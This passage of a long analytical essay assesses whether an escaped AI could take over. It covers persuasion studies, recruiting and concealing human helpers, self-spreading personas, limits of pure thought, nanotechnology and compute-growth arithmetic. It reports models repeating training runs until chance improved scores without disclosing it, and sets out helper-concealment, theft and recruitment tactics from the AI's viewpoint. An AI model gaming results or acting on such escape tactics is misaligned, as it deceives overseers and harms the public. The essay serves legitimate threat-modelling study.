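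The AI's advantage came from writing quickly and at length. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

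An escaped AI might not have this advantage. A large model spread over a botnet, for example, would take about half an hour to write a 294-word reply. It would also have to get strangers to answer, whereas the participants had volunteered for a paid study and talked for a median of 14 minutes.

The effects had faded when 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Someone persuaded to run an errand the same afternoon may still be convinced when the time comes, but an AI that needs a person's help for a year would have to keep talking to them.

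### From opinions to actions

An AI that can change someone's opinion by 13 points may be unable to get that person to collect a parcel. Reporting an opinion by moving a slider on a screen is free and private, but a helper may have to give up time or money, explain the errand to other people, and risk a job or a prison sentence.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured actions as well, with 14,779 people in Britain. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second, after conversations that lasted seven minutes on average.

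The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and neither experiment showed a significant correlation between the two effects. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. An AI looking for helpers would therefore do better to find people who already care about something it can claim to serve than to convert people who don't.

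In a task that took a little more effort, participants could click the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

The effect on charitable giving was larger. In the study that compared AI with human experts, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. An AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by less than 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a low-stakes decision, the choice of a book, with 2,012 people.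 The share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22 to 61 percent depending on the condition, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice.

So AI has beaten skilled people at getting strangers to do small, legal and respectable things. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on risky or illegal ones, and most ethics committees would forbid it. Earlier studies also concentrated on public policy and on people in the United States and Britain, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

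Still, these averages may understate the danger, because an AI needs only a few people who will go much further than the rest, and it can talk to them for months instead of 14 minutes.

### Winning followers

Some people have already gone further without payment. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, many belonging to people who had become devoted to a *persona*, a character that a chatbot keeps up over many conversations. Most cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they multiplied from April 2025. Lopez calls the characters "spiral personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals.

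The users posted the personas' manifestos, set up websites and discussion groups for them, and campaigned for AI rights. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a newer model, and about half worked. Other users saved "spores", files from which a user could restore a particular persona later. In a comment, Lopez attributed the users' efforts partly to altruism and partly to the feeling, which the chatbots encouraged, that they were playing a special part in a new era.

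An AI needs few resources of its own to use followers like these, because they supply their own accounts and work for months, far longer than the persuasion experiments lasted. But Lopez read public posts and could not say how common the phenomenon was. The people most affected seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with mental illness or a brain injury, and people drawn to mysticism. They mostly posted online, and their work was conspicuous. Some personas wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly.

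It is also unclear whether anything was directing them. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay about these personas, thought that a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to produce vague spiritual talk for receptive people, which would explain their devotion without any plan behind it. If so, the episode shows that people are willing to work for an AI, but not that an AI can steer them to a task it chooses.

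A Florida man's case involved much greater risk. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse. According to the lawsuit, Gemini sent him to the area around Miami's airport in September 2025, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. He killed himself a few days later. TIME describes several other alleged missions, all of which failed. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

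If the allegations are true, a chatbot can lead someone to risk prison and death. No experiment has tested this. But the missions were part of a delusion, and they achieved nothing that an AI could use. A deluded person would also be an unreliable helper, and his family, the police or a doctor might intervene at any time.

### Personas that spread

*Persona Parasitology* treats the text that produces a persona as a parasite that lives in models and people and spreads between them. A parasite that depends on a long relationship with one host does best if the host stays well, so the essay expects private companions to become less harmful. A persona that spreads through its user's public posts can do more damage, because the user only has to function long enough to post. The essay also predicts distinct variants for different routes of spread and different audiences, and it would count finding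 the same uniform personas in late 2026 as evidence against the theory.

A persona of this kind owns nothing. It exists as text that a company's model continues on the company's servers, usually through the user's account. The company can retrain the model, delete the account or withdraw the model. The essay acknowledges that replacing models every few months may wipe out whole lines of personas.

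Users can reduce this dependence by moving a persona to another model. In *Persona self replication experiment*, researchers trained GPT-4o to support a persona taken from online communities, then had the persona direct its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. The original persona had trouble telling the transferred version from itself. A persona on Llama no longer depends on OpenAI, but somebody still has to provide a computer to run it.

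*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes agents that would not need a human to spread them. Each agent is defined by about 50 kilobytes of text files, which it could upload in about a second, whereas a large model's weights take hours. The agent would then pay to use a model provider's model. The provider could cut it off, but the agent could switch to another provider or, as open models improve, use one of those.

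The essay acknowledges that people might help such agents because the agents persuade or pay them, or for ideological reasons. It mentions one young entrepreneur who wanted to build self-replicating agents and release them. A lone AI would not have to pay someone who volunteers because the idea is exciting, and it might find such a person by searching, without persuading anybody.

### Helpers who talk

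Each helper is also someone who could give the AI away. A helper can tell a friend or go to the police, and investigators can trace a parcel, a phone or a payment to that person's door. Suppose each helper has a 2 percent chance per month of exposing the operation, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ helpers all keep it hidden for $m$ months is

$$0.98^{\,nm}.$$

The chance that no helper exposes the AI over a year is about 78 percent with one helper, 30 percent with five, and under 1 percent with twenty. The AI can improve these odds by telling each helper very little. Someone who believes they are forwarding parcels for an ordinary shop has no secret to reveal, and might lead investigators only to a rented mailbox.

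Some helpers will ask to meet. An AI can use a synthetic face on a video call, but an in-person meeting requires another human to play the boss, and that human has to know or guess more than the other helpers.

Having no body is less of an obstacle to recruiting people than it sounds, because many people already work for employers they have never met. Ordinary firms hire remote staff after a few video calls, and some of the ransomware group Conti's workers apparently did not know what kind of organisation paid them. Online fraud depends on people who forward stolen goods from home or pass stolen money through their bank accounts, often for a manager they know only from messages.

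Christina Chapman of Arizona kept laptops running in her home so that North Korean workers abroad could pose as Americans and hold remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million before the authorities stopped it, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Chapman gave the workers an address and a local presence, which is much of what an AI without a body would need, though the workers also had the backing of a state.

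Fraudsters can keep operating after they lose helpers like her, because they can recruit others. An AI could likewise replace people who collect parcels or lend their bank accounts. It would have more trouble replacing a skilled biologist or engineer, who would also be more likely to ask what the work was for.

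## Whether thinking can replace experiments

The helper in the mail-order protein story can be an amateur because the AI has already worked out how its proteins will fold, join up and behave in the beaker, and it is right the first time. If it had to test its designs, it would need a laboratory, skilled staff and a lot of time, all of which would be hard for a lone AI to get.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, attacked this story as "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, an essay he posted on his blog The Technium in late 2008. He quotes a version in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in a few hours and has the parts of a nanomachine within days. Kelly sees nothing to prevent people from building a machine as clever as they are, and probably a cleverer one, perhaps well before 2045. But he expects "not much" to happen the day after it appears.

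### Kelly's argument

Kelly argues that people don't know how a cell ages because nobody has collected the right data, and that reading every published paper wouldn't supply it. He says physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Collecting data takes equipment and time. A superintelligence may think in an instant, but it can't design an experiment on living things that outruns a cell's metabolism, so such experiments still take days, months or years. Simulation doesn't remove the delay, because somebody has to check the simulation against real data. Kelly concludes that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but would not produce a burst of discoveries in its first days.

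If this argument about speed is right, the protein story's one-week timetable is wrong, but an AI that needed five years could still end up in control. Delay is a bigger problem for a lone AI than for an ordinary research project, though, because the AI has to stay hidden while it waits. If each helper has a 2 percent chance per month of exposing the AI's laboratory, a laboratory with four staff has about a 5 percent chance of staying secret for three years.

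Kelly returned to thinkism in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, listing it last among five assumptions he thinks people make without evidence when they fear an AI takeover. He adds that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. That is probably true, but a useful model can leave out nearly everything. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without tracking the Moon's molecules. With cells, though, nobody yet knows which details are safe to ignore, and finding out takes experiments.

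He also applies the argument to the intelligence explosion. He writes that inventing a better kind of mind takes data and trial and error as well as cleverness, so an AI could not invent a cleverer AI by thinking alone. In a shorter piece, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he writes that imaginative people often succeed where the smartest fail, and that persistent people sometimes do. The point about persistence helps his case least, since a program can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for its computer.

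### Late inventions and faster experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, lists inventions that people could have made long before they did. The Greeks and Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Craftsmen made lenses 2,700 years ago, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. A Greek device from about 100 BC used some thirty bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, and nobody made a comparable mechanism for another 1,400 years.

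These cases are good evidence that thinking is sometimes the bottleneck, but we can pick them out only in hindsight. People with silk and a fire in 100 BC could have had many other ideas that seemed as plausible as the balloon but would not have worked, and they would have had to try them to find out which ones did.

The blogger also thinks an AI could speed up experimental work by running each experiment faster, using less material, doing many at once and choosing the most informative ones. One robotic system tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The Second World War serves as a precedent, because governments developed jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years.

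Running more experiments at once does not shorten the longest one, since a thousand mice age no faster than one mouse. The wartime scientists also had funding from several governments. Nearly everything on the blogger's list requires equipment, which an AI that starts with minimal assets doesn't have.

Choosing better experiments is the exception, because it needs only thought. In one recent test, AI agents had to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts heat, using a simulator and four experiments of their own design. In some versions, the simulator left out part of the physics, and among models at their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reliably coped with that. So the best models of late 2026 can learn a lot from a few experiments, but they still need to run some.

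### How much one bit can tell

Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim for what thinking alone can do in *That Alien Message*. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would seriously consider Einstein's. To make this believable, he tells a story in which humans work out the physics of another universe from a few images.

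Yudkowsky concedes that there is a limit. One bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose the answer is yes with probability $p$. A yes rules out everything that predicted no, which had a total probability of $1-p$, and a no rules out the other $p$. On average, the answer rules out

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

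which is never more than one half and reaches it only when $p = 1/2$.

If there are 1,024 possible laws of nature, all equally likely, a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly leaves 512, the next leaves 256, and after ten such questions only one is left. No method can reliably find the right law with fewer yes-or-no questions. A badly chosen question, such as "Is it law number one?", gets the answer no 1,023 times out of 1,024 and on average rules out only about 0.2 percent of the possibilities.

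Yudkowsky argues that human scientists come nowhere near this limit. Each image in his story has 4,194,304 bits, enough in principle to pick out one possibility from $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$, whereas Einstein's equations would fit in a short computer program. But he also notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is not correlated with, and this condition matters more than the number of bits. For example, a photograph with 400 million pixels reveals almost nothing about a room if the photographer left the lens cap on.

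What looks like deduction from very little also often depends on prior knowledge. *Think Twice* describes a portrait of Napoleon just six pixels by seven, about 168 bits, which half of the people in one study recognised. They recognised it because they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face from about a thousand famous ones takes about ten bits, so 168 bits are more than enough. Someone who had never seen Napoleon's face could not have worked it out from the same picture.

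To use every bit of data perfectly, an AI would have to compare every theory that could explain it, which takes infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to perfect use. A lone AI on one rented server would be further from it than most.

### The falling apple

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the apple claim in detail. According to Newton, all masses attract one another, so two falling apples should drift together. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the pull is

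$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}.$$

In ten seconds, the gravitational pull between the apples would move each one about 1.3 nanometres, roughly a millionth of a millimetre. titotal's figure is more than ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple over seven billion times as hard. On a webcam, the apples would fall side by side without approaching each other, and a viewer who had never heard of the Earth would count that as evidence against Newton's theory of gravity.

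Many theories could explain the fall. The ground might pull equally on everything, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a viewer who prefers simple theories would rank it low.

The spaceship is a more interesting alternative than titotal allows. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that somebody in a closed, accelerating box could not tell the acceleration from gravity. A mind that took the spaceship seriously would have started on the same reasoning, but it could not have known that the reasoning was correct. The evidence that convinced physicists included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and a bending of starlight near the Sun of about a two-thousandth of a degree, which astronomers could photograph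 only during an eclipse.

Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis. titotal thinks what matters is whether it could achieve anything with the theory, which would require some reason to think the theory true. The apple and the grass in titotal's own test pictures came from computer animations whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

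titotal grants that no real AI would be so short of data. It would start with the internet, including the work of Henry Cavendish, who measured the pull between two balls in the eighteenth century with a 160-kilogram weight, a purpose-built balance and a draught-proof enclosure. A takeover plan that depends on new science therefore works without a laboratory only if people have already done the experiments it needs and published the results.

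### What followed protein folding

In 2020 AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program trained on protein shapes that people had already found by experiment, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

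AlphaFold is evidence for both sides. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years, so it depended on an enormous number of experiments, as Kelly would expect. But anyone could download those measurements, so an AI with an internet connection would not have needed its own laboratory.

Scientists soon moved from predicting natural proteins to designing new ones. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein. Laboratories now routinely design proteins that stick to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. They still make a batch of designs, test them and throw away the failures. When researchers introduced RFdiffusion, a leading design program, in 2023, about one in five of the target-binding proteins it designed worked.

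The AI in Yudkowsky's story cannot discard failed designs. If its machine needed ten new proteins and each had an independent one-in-five chance of working, all ten would work about once in ten million attempts. At 95 percent each, all ten would work about 60 percent of the time. The plan therefore depends on designs that almost always work, and designers usually get that good by testing many designs.

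Nobody has used these tools to make anything like the story's machine, which takes instructions and builds other machines. Besides a protein's shape, its designer has to predict how it moves, what else in the mixture it will stick to, and whether it can put other molecules where they should go. Solving protein folding would have put an AI ahead of everyone else in 2006, but it no longer would, because every laboratory can now use the software.

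### Machines made of diamond

Even a working protein machine would be only a first stage. In Yudkowsky's later version of the story, it leads to "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, traced the phrase to a 2021 Twitter post by Yudkowsky and then looked into the closest real research.

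That research grew out of Eric Drexler's 1991 designs for factories that would build things molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s a small group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to make such a factory from diamond-like carbon, which is stiff enough to hold its shape at that scale. The group hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

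The first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small cannot grip anything, so it has to bond with the atoms and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which may pull the brick off too. In one of the group's simulations, the better of two tools failed to leave the atoms behind in four of five attempts, and the other failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse. In a later, more detailed simulation, the better tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

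Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic. After ten months, the team had a few blurred images of a diamond surface. The imaging needle loses its fine point on diamond, and the experimenters can restore the point only by moving the needle to a piece of metal and back. They turned to silicon and built a tiny switch that a needle could flip. By about 2013, published work on the diamond project had almost stopped.

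The theorists spent years improving a tool that nobody could test, because of a problem with needles that their calculations did not cover. This is the kind of obstacle Kelly had in mind. titotal guesses that at the current pace such factories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible.

Some people doubt that tiny machines would be much better than living cells. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay named after the fear of runaway self-copying machines, goes through their proposed advantages. For example, a machine that melted its materials, as most 3D printers do, could not keep one spot much hotter than the next at such a small scale. A machine made largely of rare elements would run short of them, just as algae often run short of iron.

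Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that titotal had missed the main question of whether a million superintelligences could do in a few years what human scientists could not. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5 percent chance that it would use diamond-like material. titotal agreed that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria are very probably possible, so the two disagreed mainly about how long it would take to invent them.

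According to titotal, laboratory work is the bottleneck, because human technicians work at human speed and an AI that wanted to replace them would first need humans to build an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo answered that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" could build one in a few years at most, and perhaps in less than a year. That may be true, but AIs that command a nation already have a large part of what nanotechnology was supposed to give them. If AIs need a nation's help to invent nanotechnology, an AI with only an email account can't use it to get started.

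Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", because the older word made people worry about one particular material. Muireall, another commenter, explained a possible drawback of changing the material. Drexler's designs rely on stiffness to place every atom precisely. Softer machines would work more like living cells, in which molecules drift, steps often fail, and the system has to keep repairing itself.

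In another online discussion, one person guessed that 10,000 of the best engineers would have a 40 percent chance of designing working nanotechnology if they had a billion years to think and a huge but fixed supply of computing, but no useful experiments. Another, who runs a company trying to build nanotechnology, thought they would have no chance, and compared it to giving them a billion years to guess how many fingers a person is holding up behind their back.

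The comparison is unfair in one way, because nothing the engineers know determines the number of fingers, whereas equations physicists have had for about a century determine how atoms behave. But nobody can solve those equations exactly for more than a few particles, so designers use approximations, and some reactions that looked promising in approximate calculations have failed in the laboratory. Better calculations would take more computing power, which is a problem for an AI that wants nanotechnology partly to build better computers.

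### Which fields need new data

Mathematics needs no experiments, and AI has recently made major progress there. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

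Breaking into software is similar. An AI can often download the target program, try attacks on its own copy and see immediately whether they work. This is probably one reason AIs have become good at hacking so quickly.

Kelly's argument works best for drugs. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, needed about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to a candidate treatment for a lung disease. Testing it in people took much longer, and by mid-2025 the company had results from a 12-week placebo-controlled trial with 71 patients. Trials are necessary because about nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market. Some of the time spent on trials goes to protecting patients, which an AI might not care about, but it would still have to wait to see what a drug does.

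Materials science falls somewhere in between. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots greatly sped up the experiments, but the software that interpreted the results made mistakes that experienced chemists noticed.

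AI research happens entirely on computers, but a single experiment can be expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train an existing model further. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about as much as one eight-GPU server provides in 16 days. Epoch compared their results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method recently, and neither model had seen it.

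On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by adapting older methods. This fell to 15 percent when Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Sol did not mention this in its write-up, and Fable mentioned it only in passing. This behavior could be a bigger problem than the low scores for an AI working alone, because nobody else would notice that its discoveries were due to chance.

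Newer models, which had probably read about the human method during training, did better but still fell short of it. Having the idea was not enough, which fits Kelly's claim that inventing better minds takes more than thought.

AIs do much better when each experiment is quick and the score is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten measurable faults in other models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The strongest models did far better than the rest, but every part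 of their winning methods resembled something already published.

An escaped AI could use the same approach on a small scale. One eight-GPU server could run 384 half-hour experiments a day. That would be enough to find many small improvements, but not to check them at a larger scale.

The table compares the fields by how someone finds out whether an idea works.

| Field | Test | Time for one test | What a lone AI would need |
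|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof | Seconds to days | Computing power |
| Software flaws | Attack a copy of the program | Seconds to hours | Computing power and the program |
| AI training methods | Train a model and measure it | Half an hour to months | From one GPU to many thousands |
| Materials | Make a sample and analyse it | Hours to days | A laboratory |
| Drugs | Try it on cells, animals and patients | Days to years | Laboratories, staff and patients |

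### Brains, elephants and culture

Some of the confidence in pure thought comes from Bostrom's argument that people dominate other animals because slightly better minds let them pass on more of what they learn. Davis (2014) answered in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that a superintelligence might be smarter than us without dominating us, as an elephant is smarter than a mouse but does not dominate it.

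Elephants are a good example of why neither brain size nor the total number of neurons is enough to give a species power. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. However, the blogger who replied to Kelly cited research showing that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The blogger argued that if a larger brain of the same kind made us so different from chimpanzees, making it larger still might do the same again.

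Davis also thought that running a mind faster only saves time, since a machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if you wait ten times as long. That is true, but somebody trying to stop a fast opponent can't wait. In Kelly's view, thinking faster would still make little difference, because a cell grows at the same speed however fast the scientist thinks.

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI replied that Davis had attacked stronger claims than Bostrom made. Bostrom never said that intelligence could be infinite or would make an AI omnipotent. The correction is fair, but a lone AI that starts with nothing could take over only if its intelligence gave it a great deal of power.

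Many anthropologists think shared culture matters more than individual intelligence. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and tools, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived. They ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably prepared it without removing a substance that destroys a vitamin. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha fed him. The Yandruwandha had inherited the results of many generations of trial and error, so they did not need to be cleverer than the explorers to survive there.

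Culture in this sense is largely knowledge from past experiments. If it is the main source of human power, people did not become dominant by thinking alone, and an AI's best asset may be what it has read. But people leave a lot of what they know out of their writing, such as how to keep a needle sharp enough to image a diamond. Moriarty's team worked on that for months and found it hard.

An AI might also be better than people at sharing culture. People take years to teach each other a skill. In an example that *Think Twice* quotes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a program that learns to earn 10 percent more per dollar of computing can replace every weaker copy at once. But a culture grows because many people try different things, and copies of one AI would tend to try the same ones. Faster sharing would probably help a large and varied population of AIs more than a single escaped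 program.

### Stealing and trading need no new science

Kelly's objection does little to undermine the later takeover stories. Gwern's Clippy supports itself by theft, and Sable supports itself by theft, scams and freelance work for months before it needs any biology. Clippy does have to discover software flaws, but a program can do that by testing software on the computers it already has. The thieves who took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit didn't have to learn anything new about nature either.

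An AI with money could also pay for experiments. Commercial laboratories run tests for customers they have never met, and the results might be worth more than they cost. Paying extra can get a test started sooner, but it won't make cells grow faster. The staff would also see what they were testing, and an unusual series of orders might make them curious.

An AI that relied only on theft and trade would avoid these delays, but it would have no technology that its opponents lacked. To defeat them, it would have to get more of the existing technology than they had, or use it better.

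## Growing from a small foothold to dominance

An AI that lived by theft and trade could keep a few servers running for years without gaining power over anyone. Its opponents would be companies and governments that own most of the world's computers, factories and weapons and have capable AIs of their own. Their resources would also keep growing, so to become dominant the AI would have to increase its share of the world's resources. It could double its own repeatedly and still fall further behind if everyone else's doubled more often.

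Suppose the AI's resources grow at a steady rate $g$ and the world's at a rate $G$. If the AI starts with a share $s_0$, its share after a time $t$ is

$$s(t) = s_0\,e^{(g-G)t}.$$

The AI's share of the world's resources grows only at $g - G$, its own growth rate minus the world's. An AI that starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources and grows as fast as the world will always have a ten-thousandth, however rich it becomes.

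### From 2,000 GPUs to one percent

Computing power is the easiest resource to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s needed to match a chip's top speed at simple arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were probably running.

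Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gets 2,000 GPUs as its first independent base. If those are H100s, they make up 0.01 percent of 20 million. To reach one percent, or 200,000, the AI would have to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. To do that in a year, even if no one else added any GPUs, it would have to double its own every 55 days.

But the rest of the world is buying GPUs too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. After another year at that rate, one percent of the stock would be 520,000 H100-equivalents, and the AI would have to grow 260-fold to reach it.

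| Time allowed | Doubling time needed if the world stands still | Doubling time needed if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year | One percent of the growing stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55 days | 46 days | 520,000 |
| 2 years | 110 days | 78 days | 1.35 million |
| 3 years | 165 days | 102 days | 3.5 million |

Epoch's estimates of chip numbers are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. An error that large in the total would change the 55 days to 50 or 60, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact count.

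OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A lone AI growing at that rate would reach one percent of the world's computing power in a little over three years if the world's total stayed fixed, but it would need nearly eleven years if the total grew 2.6-fold a year.

One percent is also far from dominance. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large data centres, finished or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. Each site averages just under 200,000, so one percent of the 2025 stock would equal roughly one average site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading AI developers used in December 2025.

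| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Multiple of 2,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 870 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 790 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 600 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 500 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 310 |

An AI with 200,000 GPUs would still have only a third as many as the smallest of these companies. At the median rental price of $3.39 an hour, 2,000 H100s cost about $59 million a year and 520,000 cost about $15 billion, close to the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would have paid for 520,000 H100s for about five weeks.

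An AI could in principle grow much faster than this. If it could pay for a copy of itself every ten days, as in the earlier example of an agent with cheap servers and steady customers, it would go from 2,000 GPUs to one percent of the world's stock in about ten weeks. Growth in the world's stock would delay it by less than three days. But in the last ten days it would have to rent more than 100,000 GPUs and find customers just as quickly.

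### The shortage of 2026

Nobody could easily rent that many GPUs at short notice in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at busy times, and that OpenAI began closing its video-generation platform while use of its coding assistant soared. Nearly all specialised AI chips come from one company in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a buyer who is turned away can't simply find another factory. Memory chips, which every GPU server needs in large quantities, are also scarce.

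Epoch AI reports that by May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year. That increase alone would wipe out the $5 an hour that the agent in the earlier example had left after paying $20 in rent. A large operator has to outbid companies like Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one.

The shortage does not slow the rest of the world as much as it slows a lone AI, because the 2.6-fold growth happened during the shortage. The big buyers had reserved the new chips in advance. A lone AI would therefore still have to double every 46 days to reach one percent within a year, while facing higher prices and fewer sellers willing to take on a new customer.

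A GPU shortage also makes theft harder. Owners may not notice an intruder when GPUs are plentiful and some sit idle, but when customers are waiting for every hour of GPU time, an owner soon finds out that servers are busy with work nobody paid for.

Counting H100-equivalents probably understates how fast the world's AI computing capacity is growing. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips have better memory and faster links between chips as well as more raw speed. To keep up by that measure, the AI would have to double its capacity about every 41 days. An AI that could only get older GPUs would miss most of these gains.

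### Whether one project could outgrow everyone else

A critic attributes a general version of this argument to Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, and Paul Christiano. On this view, an actor needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world, so it must either start out very large, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. An intelligence explosion in one place could produce such growth, but they think many organisations would more likely share in that growth. The critic mainly objects that small bands of conquerors have defeated whole empires, so an actor may not need that much power.

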